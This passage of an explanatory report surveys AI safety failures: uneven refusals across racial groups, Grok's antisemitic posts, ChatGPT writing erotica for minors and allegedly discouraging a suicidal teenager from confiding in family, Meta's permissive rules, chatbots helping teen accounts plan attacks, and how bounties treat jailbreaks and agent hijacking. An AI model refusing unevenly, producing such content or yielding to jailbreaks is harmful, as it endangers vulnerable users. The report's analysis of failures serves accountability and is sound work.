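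The bias an audit finds can depend on what it counts as a refusal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, with users who either stated their race or only wrote in a dialect. Gemma gave evasive answers to 28.6 percent of prompts from users who said they were Black and 20.0 percent from those who said they were white. When African American English was the only clue to race, the rate was 5.3 percent, close to the 4.3 percent for the white comparison group. There were only 38 open refusals, and users who said they were white received more of them than any other group. An audit that counted only open refusals would have missed nearly all of the disparity and might have reported that it ran in the opposite direction.

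*VISTA* (2026) put questions about photos of people to six models, two of which refused often and unevenly across groups. Phi-3.5-Vision declined to answer for 64.7 percent of the photos of Asian people and 49.1 percent of those of Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL also refused most often for photos of Asian people. The other four models refused no more than 2.2 percent of the time for any group.

Other tests found small gaps or none. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) confirms that words for a group can trigger refusals of harmless prompts, but after adjusting for how many of the prompts about each group were toxic, it found gaps that reached only 1.16 percent in one model and 2.16 percent in another. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 11 percent of prompts for both standard and African American English when given the two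 versions together. This is limited evidence of equal treatment, because a model that receives both versions in one prompt has little opportunity to refuse only one.

### Choosing a reference

Every share ratio needs a reference population, and the choice can greatly change the result. At most 20 percent of Gupta and Brown's pictures of a "cleaner" showed women. Women make up about 29 percent of US janitors and 89 percent of maids and housekeepers, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46 percent. The ratio is therefore at most 0.69 with janitors as the reference, 0.22 with maids and housekeepers, and 0.43 with the weighted average.

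Many audits measure bias against current population statistics. Peinl, for example, defines bias as an unfair deviation from those statistics when the prompt is neutral. Matching them gives a picture of the world as it is, which is presumably what someone illustrating a report on the fire service wants. But the results of past discrimination then count as correct, and the auditor has to choose which country's statistics to use. Most of the audits here use US figures, although the products have users worldwide.

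Others want equal shares. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used each model to make 50 images for each of 30 professions and counted any significant departure from an equal split between men and women as bias. This standard avoids copying old inequalities, but half of all pictured firefighters would be women, which would mislead readers who take the pictures as information. For ethnicity, the target also depends on how many groups one distinguishes.

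Some measures implicitly favor equal shares. Shannon entropy, for example, is highest when all groups are equally common. According to the consulting firm OwnYourAI, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o image generation reports that the model's output is more varied than DALL-E 3's by this measure.

In Contreras' figures, the ranking of products changes with the choice. The table compares the average share of men in the real jobs with their share in images generated by Amazon's Titan and Nova Canvas and by Runway's Gen-4.

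| | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Other jobs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 17% | 50% | 49% |
| Titan Image Generator v2 | 75% | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 38% | 44% | 49% |
| Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 40% | 47% |

The three models differ within the male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, although all three look balanced in the last column. Titan is closest to the workforce and Nova Canvas is closest to equal shares, while Gen-4 is far more stereotyped than either. Each figure for a single job category is based on at most 25 images, so differences of a few points mean little. Titan also refused 9 of the 25 prompts for male-dominated jobs, mostly ones about authority figures, so its good score leaves out images that might have been among the most stereotyped.

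Historical accuracy is the obvious standard when a prompt names a time and place. A picture of German soldiers in 1943 would not be sensible if it showed demographic groups in equal shares or in the proportions of today's population. But accuracy is hard to achieve. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that image-editing models tend to change colors and add generic props instead of making changes that fit the era. Some users also want an unhistorical cast, as theater directors often do, and the generator should then follow the request.

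No single demographic benchmark suits every prompt. If a prompt asks for a doctor without further detail, a generator could defensibly match current statistics or show each group equally often. A company should publish which one it aims for, so that outsiders can tell whether a skewed result is a mistake or deliberate.

### Whether bias is a filter failure

Ordinary bias is arguably not a filter failure. A content filter checks one request or picture at a time, and a picture of a white male chief executive breaks no rule. The skew appears only across many pictures, so no threshold would catch it, and blocking some of the pictures would leave the users who requested them with nothing. Developers have to correct the bias where it arises, in the training data, the image model or the rewriting step. The large differences between the generators in Contreras' test suggest that they can. However,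 Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) found that stereotypes persisted in DALL-E despite OpenAI's guardrails, and it calls technical fixes insufficient.

The opposing argument is that if a company adds an instruction against stereotypes and the pictures stay skewed or become absurd, a safeguard has failed by the company's own standard. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, lists the bias that Bloomberg found as an incident. Some biased output is also recognizable in a single picture. In the University of Washington study, Stable Diffusion's own filter withheld some of the sexualized pictures but let others through, and those are ordinary missed cases. A classifier can likewise judge hateful text, such as Grok's antisemitic posts, one message at a time.

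Skewed defaults, such as the scarcity of women among generated doctors, are more convincingly classified as separate from filter failures. A stricter nudity filter would not put more women among the doctors, and if it flagged women more readily than men, it could remove some of the few who were there. Gemini's Black Nazi soldiers came from a faulty correction, which a better content filter would not have repaired. Gemini's refusals and the blocks by nudity classifiers that flag women too readily fit better as filter failures, because they are wrongful blocks that a developer can count separately for each group.

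## Failures in text generators: faulty code, changed instructions, long conversations and permissive rules

Between April and August 2025, four failures of text generators became public, each with a different cause. ChatGPT wrote erotica for accounts registered to minors because of what OpenAI called a bug. Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, on the day the parents of a dead teenager sued the company. An internal Meta document permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, so these conversations did not violate the company's rules.

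### Erotica for accounts registered to minors

In late April 2025 the news site TechCrunch tested ChatGPT's limits on sexual content. ChatGPT produced graphic erotica, even for an account registered to a fictional 13-year-old, according to a summary by htxt, a South African technology site. OpenAI replied that its Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, restricts erotica to narrow contexts such as scientific or historical writing. It said "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines". Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025) reported on April 30 that OpenAI was fixing the bug.

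ChatGPT's output broke OpenAI's own rule. OpenAI had the user's age on file, which makes this failure harder to excuse than misjudging someone's age from a photo. OpenAI did not explain what the bug was. The software may have failed to pass the account's age to the model, which would be an ordinary coding error. Or a change in training may have made the model too willing to write such text, which would be closer to a badly trained filter, although a company could call either problem a bug.

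The AI Incident Database's *Minors interacting with Google Gemini* lists a similar case from spring 2025, in which Gemini reportedly produced sexual role-play for a journalist using an account registered to a minor.

### Estimating a user's age

A fix for accounts registered to minors does not protect a 14-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old, so in January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses, including account age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and stated age. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, among other things. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

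ChatGPT's age estimates err in both directions. The model took minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarizes in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. This error matters mostly for minors who gave a false age, because ChatGPT applies the restrictions to anyone who says they are under 18. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who don't want to submit a selfie.

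The harm from a wrong age estimate depends on what adults are allowed to see. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with erotica for verified adults, but some of its staff objected that minors would get in. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reports that the company dropped the plan in 2026. A 15-year-old whom the model misclassifies as an adult therefore gains access to less than she would have under that plan.

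In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for minors in a teen version of ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to place users in this version automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the teen version through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, is based on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, which is the best evidence here that OpenAI fixed the fault of April 2025.

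The age estimates did much worse. Over many days of testing, ChatGPT never switched accounts registered to adults to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Test accounts may lack the hours and habits of use that would help the model recognize a real teenager. But a user's statement that she is 13 is about as clear a signal as the system will ever get. Grok seems to have the same weakness, since Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that it did a poor job of identifying users under 18.

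### Grok's antisemitic posts

Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI told Grok in its published system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, the @Grok account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a piece for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, links these posts to the instruction.

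xAI blamed a different change. In a statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company explained that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 it had updated some code upstream of the chatbot. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions that affected how @Grok interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account's replies. The cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the apology reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

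Elon Musk gave two other explanations. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming users. Maginative reported that on July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The second explanation contradicts the apology's claim that the model was not at fault.

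The explanations are partly compatible, because an instruction can only bring out what the model is able to write. The old instructions probably triggered the posts, and the training probably determined how bad they were. Outsiders can't confidently separate their effects, because xAI changed several things at once. Musk had also announced a "significantly" improved Grok on July 4, days before the update.

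These explanations all leave out the lack of a working check on the finished text. A post that praises Hitler is easy to recognize without context, and a classifier for hateful text should have stopped it whatever the instructions were. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's first response, that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That suggests @Grok's public posts had no such check before, or only a weak one. The changed instructions caused the posts, and the missing or weak classifier let @Grok publish them.

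xAI later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. It had already promised better controls in May, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and the company blamed an unauthorized change by an employee. Some of those controls were meant to stop employees from changing the system prompt without permission, which would not have blocked an update that xAI itself seems to have approved. But xAI had also promised to monitor Grok constantly, so that it could respond faster when its automated systems missed a problem, and the July update still stayed live for 16 hours. Common Sense Media's January 2026 test still found weak guardrails and frequent violent, sexual and otherwise inappropriate material, although this describes Grok as a whole and is not a retest for antisemitism.

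### Long conversations and the Raine case

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated how severe it was.

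The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the lawsuit the first of its kind against OpenAI and notes that a judge had let most claims go ahead in an earlier case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots.

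According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for Raine's parents, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. The complaint also alleges that no safeguard ever ended a conversation and that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt.

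If these figures are right, the text classifier often worked, but there was no step for acting on the hundreds of flags it raised. OpenAI had human reviewers for conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm other people, and for privacy reasons it did not report self-harm cases to the police. The complaint also describes a failure of detection, in which a photo that Raine uploaded on the day he died scored 0 percent for self-harm risk, although his earlier messages made its meaning plain.

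The complaint also blames OpenAI's rules. It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep listening and not "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. On this account, ChatGPT did some of the harm by following its instructions, and would have done so even if its safeguards had not weakened.

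OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company answered in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. That is a fair objection to any quotation from thousands of messages, but 100 good replies don't rule out a few terrible ones, and OpenAI itself had described such a mixture in August.

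Some test results support the idea that conversation length matters. The complaint cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 percent of the time in single-prompt tests and 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The second tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a message

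The meaning of a message depends on what came before it. A man who asks what time a particular school lets out is probably a parent. If he wrote an hour earlier that he wanted to get back at his ex-wife through their daughter, the same question is alarming. A classifier that scores each message separately gives the question the same score in both cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extends the point to separate conversations, since a user can show warning signs in one chat and make the related request in another.

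A long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. If it gives an unsafe reply with probability *p* each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* replies is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent over 100 replies and 63 percent over 1,000. A model can therefore do very well on a test of single prompts and still fail most of its heaviest users at some point, even if its safeguards don't weaken.

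The errors are probably not independent, which makes things worse. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a model that has continued a dark theme for fifty messages is more likely to continue it in the fifty-first. The operator's instructions also make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. A 500-word system prompt is a third of the text when the conversation is 1,000 words long, but only about half a percent when it reaches 100,000. If developers mostly teach refusals with short examples, the model has also had little training in refusing late in a long exchange. OpenAI has not explained which of these matters most.

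Scoring the whole conversation, the obvious remedy, creates its own problems. A student who discusses *Hamlet* for an evening may mention suicide twenty times, and a filter that simply adds up the flags will wrongly flag her conversation. Whole-conversation scoring also takes a lot of computation if a separate classifier rereads everything after each new message. In a conversation of 100 messages, it has to read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages. Judging several conversations together requires keeping records of what people said at their worst moments, which many users would reasonably dislike.

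### Repairs for long conversations

By October 2025 OpenAI was sending the sensitive parts of conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, according to a company paper on its safety measures. OpenAI also updated GPT-5. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable responses on suicide rose from 77 to 91 percent, and that OpenAI said the new model was over 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations.

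In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only when there is a serious safety concern. This means ChatGPT does not have to keep the whole history, but a mistake in a note can affect later conversations. In OpenAI's tests the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

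The company reported that the May changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. It gave no starting level, but because no score can exceed 100 percent, the suicide and self-harm score must have started at 67 percent or lower, far below October's 95 percent. The model had not necessarily become worse, because OpenAI designed the newer tests around difficult cases. But the comparison shows that a figure such as "95 percent reliable" means little without a description of the test.

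Outside tests have been less encouraging. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab posed as troubled teenagers and sent thousands of messages to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. In longer conversations, however, "performance degraded dramatically", as quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*, so the weakness was not limited to ChatGPT.

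In the October 2026 test of ChatGPT's teen version, the chatbot failed to refer users to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Parental alerts also failed. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent's and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Attempts of up to an hour on other accounts didn't trigger one either. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. The testers concluded that the alerts depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. Such a system wouldn't alert the parents of a student reading *Hamlet*, but it would miss a child who opens a new account during a crisis.

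OpenAI disputes the results. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). That could explain why only the older accounts produced alerts, but not why ChatGPT missed referrals, which it makes in the conversation itself. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so it has no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

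In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine suit with 12 others that allege ChatGPT harmed users' mental health, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). A March 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database describes a complaint that Gemini, used on a school laptop, helped a 13-year-old in North Carolina plan suicide. An alert from the school's monitoring software led her parents to intervene. If the complaint is accurate, that separate software detected a danger that Gemini's own safeguards had missed. Google said it was reviewing the claims.

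### Meta's written permission

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots (Willison, 2025). One passage allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News.

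eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* adds that "acceptable" answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That is a weak defense, because a rule of this kind determines what a filter learns to stop. Suppose Meta tests a filter on 1,000 conversations with children, 50 of which are romantic, and the filter lets all 50 through. Judged by the standards, it has made no errors. Judged by a rule like OpenAI's, which keeps romantic role-play away from minors, it has missed every one of the 50. A better classifier would have followed Meta's rule more faithfully and protected children no better.

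Meta told Reuters that it had removed the examples and that they "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexual role-play between adults and minors. PC Gamer noted that the company did not comment on another passage, which allowed statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race. US senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that it was "inexplicable" that the passage on children had ever been in the document. Although Meta described that passage as an error, several departments had read and approved it, and Meta corrected it only after a reporter asked.

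The standards don't explain everything Meta's chatbots did. In April 2025, according to htxt, the Wall Street Journal got the chatbots to talk sexually in voices that imitated celebrities, including on accounts registered to minors. The standards allowed romantic talk with a child, but sexual role-play broke Meta's stated policy, so a single conversation could start as permitted output and become a missed case.

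Deleting a passage from a document doesn't change a model already trained under it. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta also promised to update its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors. In later tests of a different danger, published in March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN registered accounts for 13-year-olds with ten chatbots and asked for help planning violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped, and that Meta AI and the search chatbot Perplexity did so in virtually every exchange. Meta presumably has no rule that allows its chatbot to help a 13-year-old plan an attack, so here its filters failed to enforce the rules.

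## How companies, bug programmes and incident databases label failures

Companies are usually the first to label a failure. Meta called its rules on children an error, OpenAI called ChatGPT's erotica a bug, and X blamed adversarial users. Each description suggests who was at fault and what needs fixing, but at first only the company can check the cause.

### The companies' vocabulary

When a company labels a failure user misuse, it blames the person who typed the request, and the remedy is to suspend accounts and involve the police. X's safety account promised both in January 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Grok Deepfaked Renée Nicole Good’s Body Into a Bikini* (2026). The label is partly accurate, since users requested most of the Grok images, but the result also depended on the product. Of the 102 requests that Reuters counted in ten minutes, Grok fully carried out at least 21 and partly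 carried out others, while rival chatbots refused similar requests.

A "lapse in safeguards" is the provider's fault, but the phrase suggests that a working safeguard failed temporarily and only needs to be restored. That description fits Grok's sexual images of children, which xAI's policy prohibited. It fits the bikini edits of adults less well, because xAI apparently had no rule against most of them before January 14.

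"Bug" is narrower still, because it suggests that the policy and the design were sound and that an engineer can fix the problem by correcting one piece of code. Without an explanation from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether a bug in this sense caused ChatGPT to produce erotica.

xAI blamed an unauthorized change when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025. This puts the fault on one employee, and the repair is to restrict who can edit the system prompt. It doesn't explain why one person's edit could reach the public without review, which is the company's responsibility.

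Google attributed Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers to a tuning error. This is the most candid of the five labels, because Google admitted that its own decision had gone wrong. It also implies the slowest repair, since the company has to adjust the system and retest it. Google took about six months to let Gemini generate pictures of people again.

### Whether a missed case is a security vulnerability

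Security teams use another label, "vulnerability", for a weakness that an attacker can exploit, for example to read someone else's files. Many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mostly don't count missed cases as vulnerabilities. If they did, researchers would have a financial reason to look for missed cases, and the companies would have a routine for rating and repairing them.

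Google launched a bounty program for its AI products in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks, such as those that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Google does not consider a reward program "the right format" for harmful content and wants people to report it through the products themselves.

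Microsoft lists security vulnerabilities and "content-related issues" separately. It rates vulnerabilities by severity, from low to critical, but classifies content-related issues, which include sexual content, hate speech and unfair treatment of groups, only as in or out of scope for investigation. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities and lists content-related issues among the reports that typically earn no reward. The security team cannot accept reports of child abuse material and refers people to other channels.

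OpenAI's rules are the broadest. The safety program OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts some problems that are not security vulnerabilities, such as text on a web page that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, as well as ways around the content policy that have no demonstrable safety impact. But OpenAI may pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. It also runs private programs that pay for jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. So a company can treat bypassing a filter much like a vulnerability if it considers the danger great enough.

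Suppose a researcher finds that an edit button sends photos to the model without the usual filter. Google and Microsoft would probably take the report and pay nothing. OpenAI might pay, because the harm is direct and the fix is to connect the button to the filter. If the filter is in place but gives one beach photo a score just below the threshold, probably none of the three companies would pay for the report.

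The last result is reasonable. Every filter misses some prohibited requests, so anyone patient enough could find a missed case and claim a reward, and no patch would remove them all. A bounty would also encourage people to generate harmful images. But neither argument justifies excluding a missing filter, because researchers can demonstrate the fault with harmless test pictures and engineers can repair it like any other software fault.

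The security definition also leaves out some victims. Microsoft's program covers weaknesses that affect its customers' security. A woman whose neighbor uses an image generator to undress her in a photo may never have used the product herself, and nobody has broken into her account or taken her data.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image tool

Microsoft applied this definition in December 2023 to a report from Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who had warned the company before the Taylor Swift images spread. Jones believed he had found a way past some of the guardrails of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. On December 1 he told his managers and, on their instructions, reported it to an internal security desk. In a reply that day, quoted by GeekWire, the desk said the report didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, suggested that he contact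 OpenAI, and closed the case.

Jones wrote to OpenAI on December 9 and says he got no answer. Five days later he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He deleted the letter after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal. On January 30, 2024, days after the Swift images spread, he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state.

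Microsoft said that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI said the same about its own systems. Jones maintained that he had got around some of the safeguards. Both sides may be partly right if he obtained violent images that the filters were never set to block, in which case the weakness would have been in the filters' rules.

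By March his main complaint was that the tool, by then called Copilot Designer, added sexual content to harmless requests without any bypass. He raised this in two letters, one to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), and one to the Federal Trade Commission. The prompt "car accident" once produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. OpenAI had disclosed the previous October that an early version of DALL-E 3 had this tendency. Neither "misuse" nor "vulnerability" describes the failure, because a person who asks for a car accident isn't misusing the product and no attacker is involved.

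Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT used the same model, but its safeguards already dealt with many of these problems (O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If so, Microsoft could have prevented some of them with methods its partner was already using.

In his letter to the board, Jones also criticized how Microsoft handled reports. Concerns about AI harm went to an email address that reached five employees, and he received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office behind the address did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it. Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had advised Jones to use them. Jones answered that he had used them, and the closed case from December supports this. Microsoft's security portal has since gained a category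 for "AI derived harm", which improves at least how reports are submitted.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, describes similar problems across the industry. Even experienced researchers have trouble finding out where to send a report, and a company that receives one does not by default share it with others. The proposal builds on work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who in 2025 called for a standard report form, company programs that accept many kinds of flaws and protect researchers from legal action, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. Passing reports on would have helped with DALL-E 3, since one company made the model and another sold a product based on it.

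*FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition would have covered Jones' reports whether or not he had bypassed a filter. Because the policy can be implicit, the definition also covers content that no written rule prohibits, such as a picture altered to remove a woman's hijab, though people will disagree about what a company's implicit policy is.

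### How incident databases and hazard lists sort events

The AI Incident Database groups press reports by event and records who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. It can apply several classification schemes to each event. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that tangible harm under this scheme requires observable injury, loss or damage. Another scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts incidents by technical cause (AI Incident Database).

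The scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository has two parts. The causal part classifies events by whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The domain part sorts events into seven broad kinds of risk, such as "discrimination and toxicity" or "malicious actors and misuse" (AI Incident Database).

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. Software collects news articles and groups them into events, and a language model writes the summary and chooses the labels. An event is an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm is only possible. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event takes the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles describe only possible harm, the event is labelled a hazard even if the third reports actual harm.

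Two other lists name kinds of harm without recording incidents. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) describes twelve risks, one of which is obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a list of twelve hazards to test chatbots. Such lists help testers plan what content to look for, but are less useful for working out why content got through after an incident.

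### Coding the Grok case

The table applies these schemes to Grok's sexualized images. The MIT and OECD rows give the published codes. NIST and MLCommons don't code individual incidents, so their rows give the closest categories. Renée Good is the woman an immigration agent shot in Minneapolis.

| Scheme | Harm or hazard | Main cause | Intent | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, whole episode | Exposure to toxic content | AI | Intentional | After deployment |
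| MIT, images of Renée Good | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | AI | Intentional | After deployment |
| OECD, entry of January 2 | Human rights; psychological | No code, but the text names several | No code | No code |
| NIST profile | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | No code | No code | No code |
| MLCommons list | Child sexual exploitation; for adults, sexual content or sex-related crimes | No code | No code | No code |

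The MIT rows come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329*, which covers the whole episode, and *Incident 1385*, which an editor's note calls part of it. A program assigned the codes, placing the whole episode under discrimination and toxicity but the images of Good under malicious actors and misuse. The word "fraud" looks like a mistake, though MIT's definition of that category includes making humiliating or sexual images. More strangely, the program named the AI as the main cause of the second incident despite placing it under malicious actors.

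The label "intentional" is also hard to interpret. The field records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Grok produced what the request described, but the goal was the user's. Someone who reads only the labels "AI" and "intentional" might conclude that Grok set out to humiliate a dead woman.

The deployers named in the database vary by entry. The database lists xAI, X and Grok for the main incident, and xAI and its users for the images of Good. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026) also lists users as deployers. It concerns requests to reveal the faces of women and children that the US Justice Department had obscured in photos from the Jeffrey Epstein files. Grok allegedly generated an image for 27 of the 31 requests. Another entry, about a woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make thousands of explicit images from a childhood photo, also lists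 Grok users (AI Incident Database).

The OECD's monitor has no field for cause, but it explains its decision on each article, and the explanations conflict. Within one entry, *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry* (2026), they variously attribute the harm to a malfunction, to misuse, and to "design and deployment choices". These correspond roughly to a broken filter, a bad user and a defective product. Some also cite the company's acknowledgment of lapses in safeguards, although that acknowledgment apparently came from the chatbot.

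A single field for the main cause does not suit these images, because each one required both a request and a system that complied. Separate fields for who made the request and which safeguard should have stopped it would record both. The second field would also show whether the safeguard was missing, switched off or mistaken, which the "AI" code does not.

The choice affects statistics that policymakers use. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its classifier tagged about half of all incidents as intentional. Another page of the repository reports that the share attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Some of that rise surely comes from the spread of deepfakes, but the size of the rise depends on how the classifier treats cases like Grok's.

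### How often coders agree

Researchers measure agreement between coders with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders choose between "human" and "AI" and each uses both answers equally often. They would agree half the time by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of the incidents, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

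The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two experts independently coded ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The experts then discussed their differences and settled on joint answers. All eight language models tested matched the joint answers about cause clearly more often than the experts had first matched each other. The experts must therefore have disagreed about cause fairly often, even with the same reports and instructions.

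*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a larger study, examines 1,331 incidents involving children. Its coders double-checked a random 150. Before any discussion, their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) offers weak evidence to the contrary, based on only five security incidents. Three of its authors tagged the incidents and disagreed most about harm, probably because two of the three had less background in the subject. Agreement was higher in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies what companies and governments did after an incident. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, though it fell to 0.17 for one rare-sounding category, protections against conflicts of interest. Press reports usually describe an official response plainly, but often only the company knows the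 cause of a failure.

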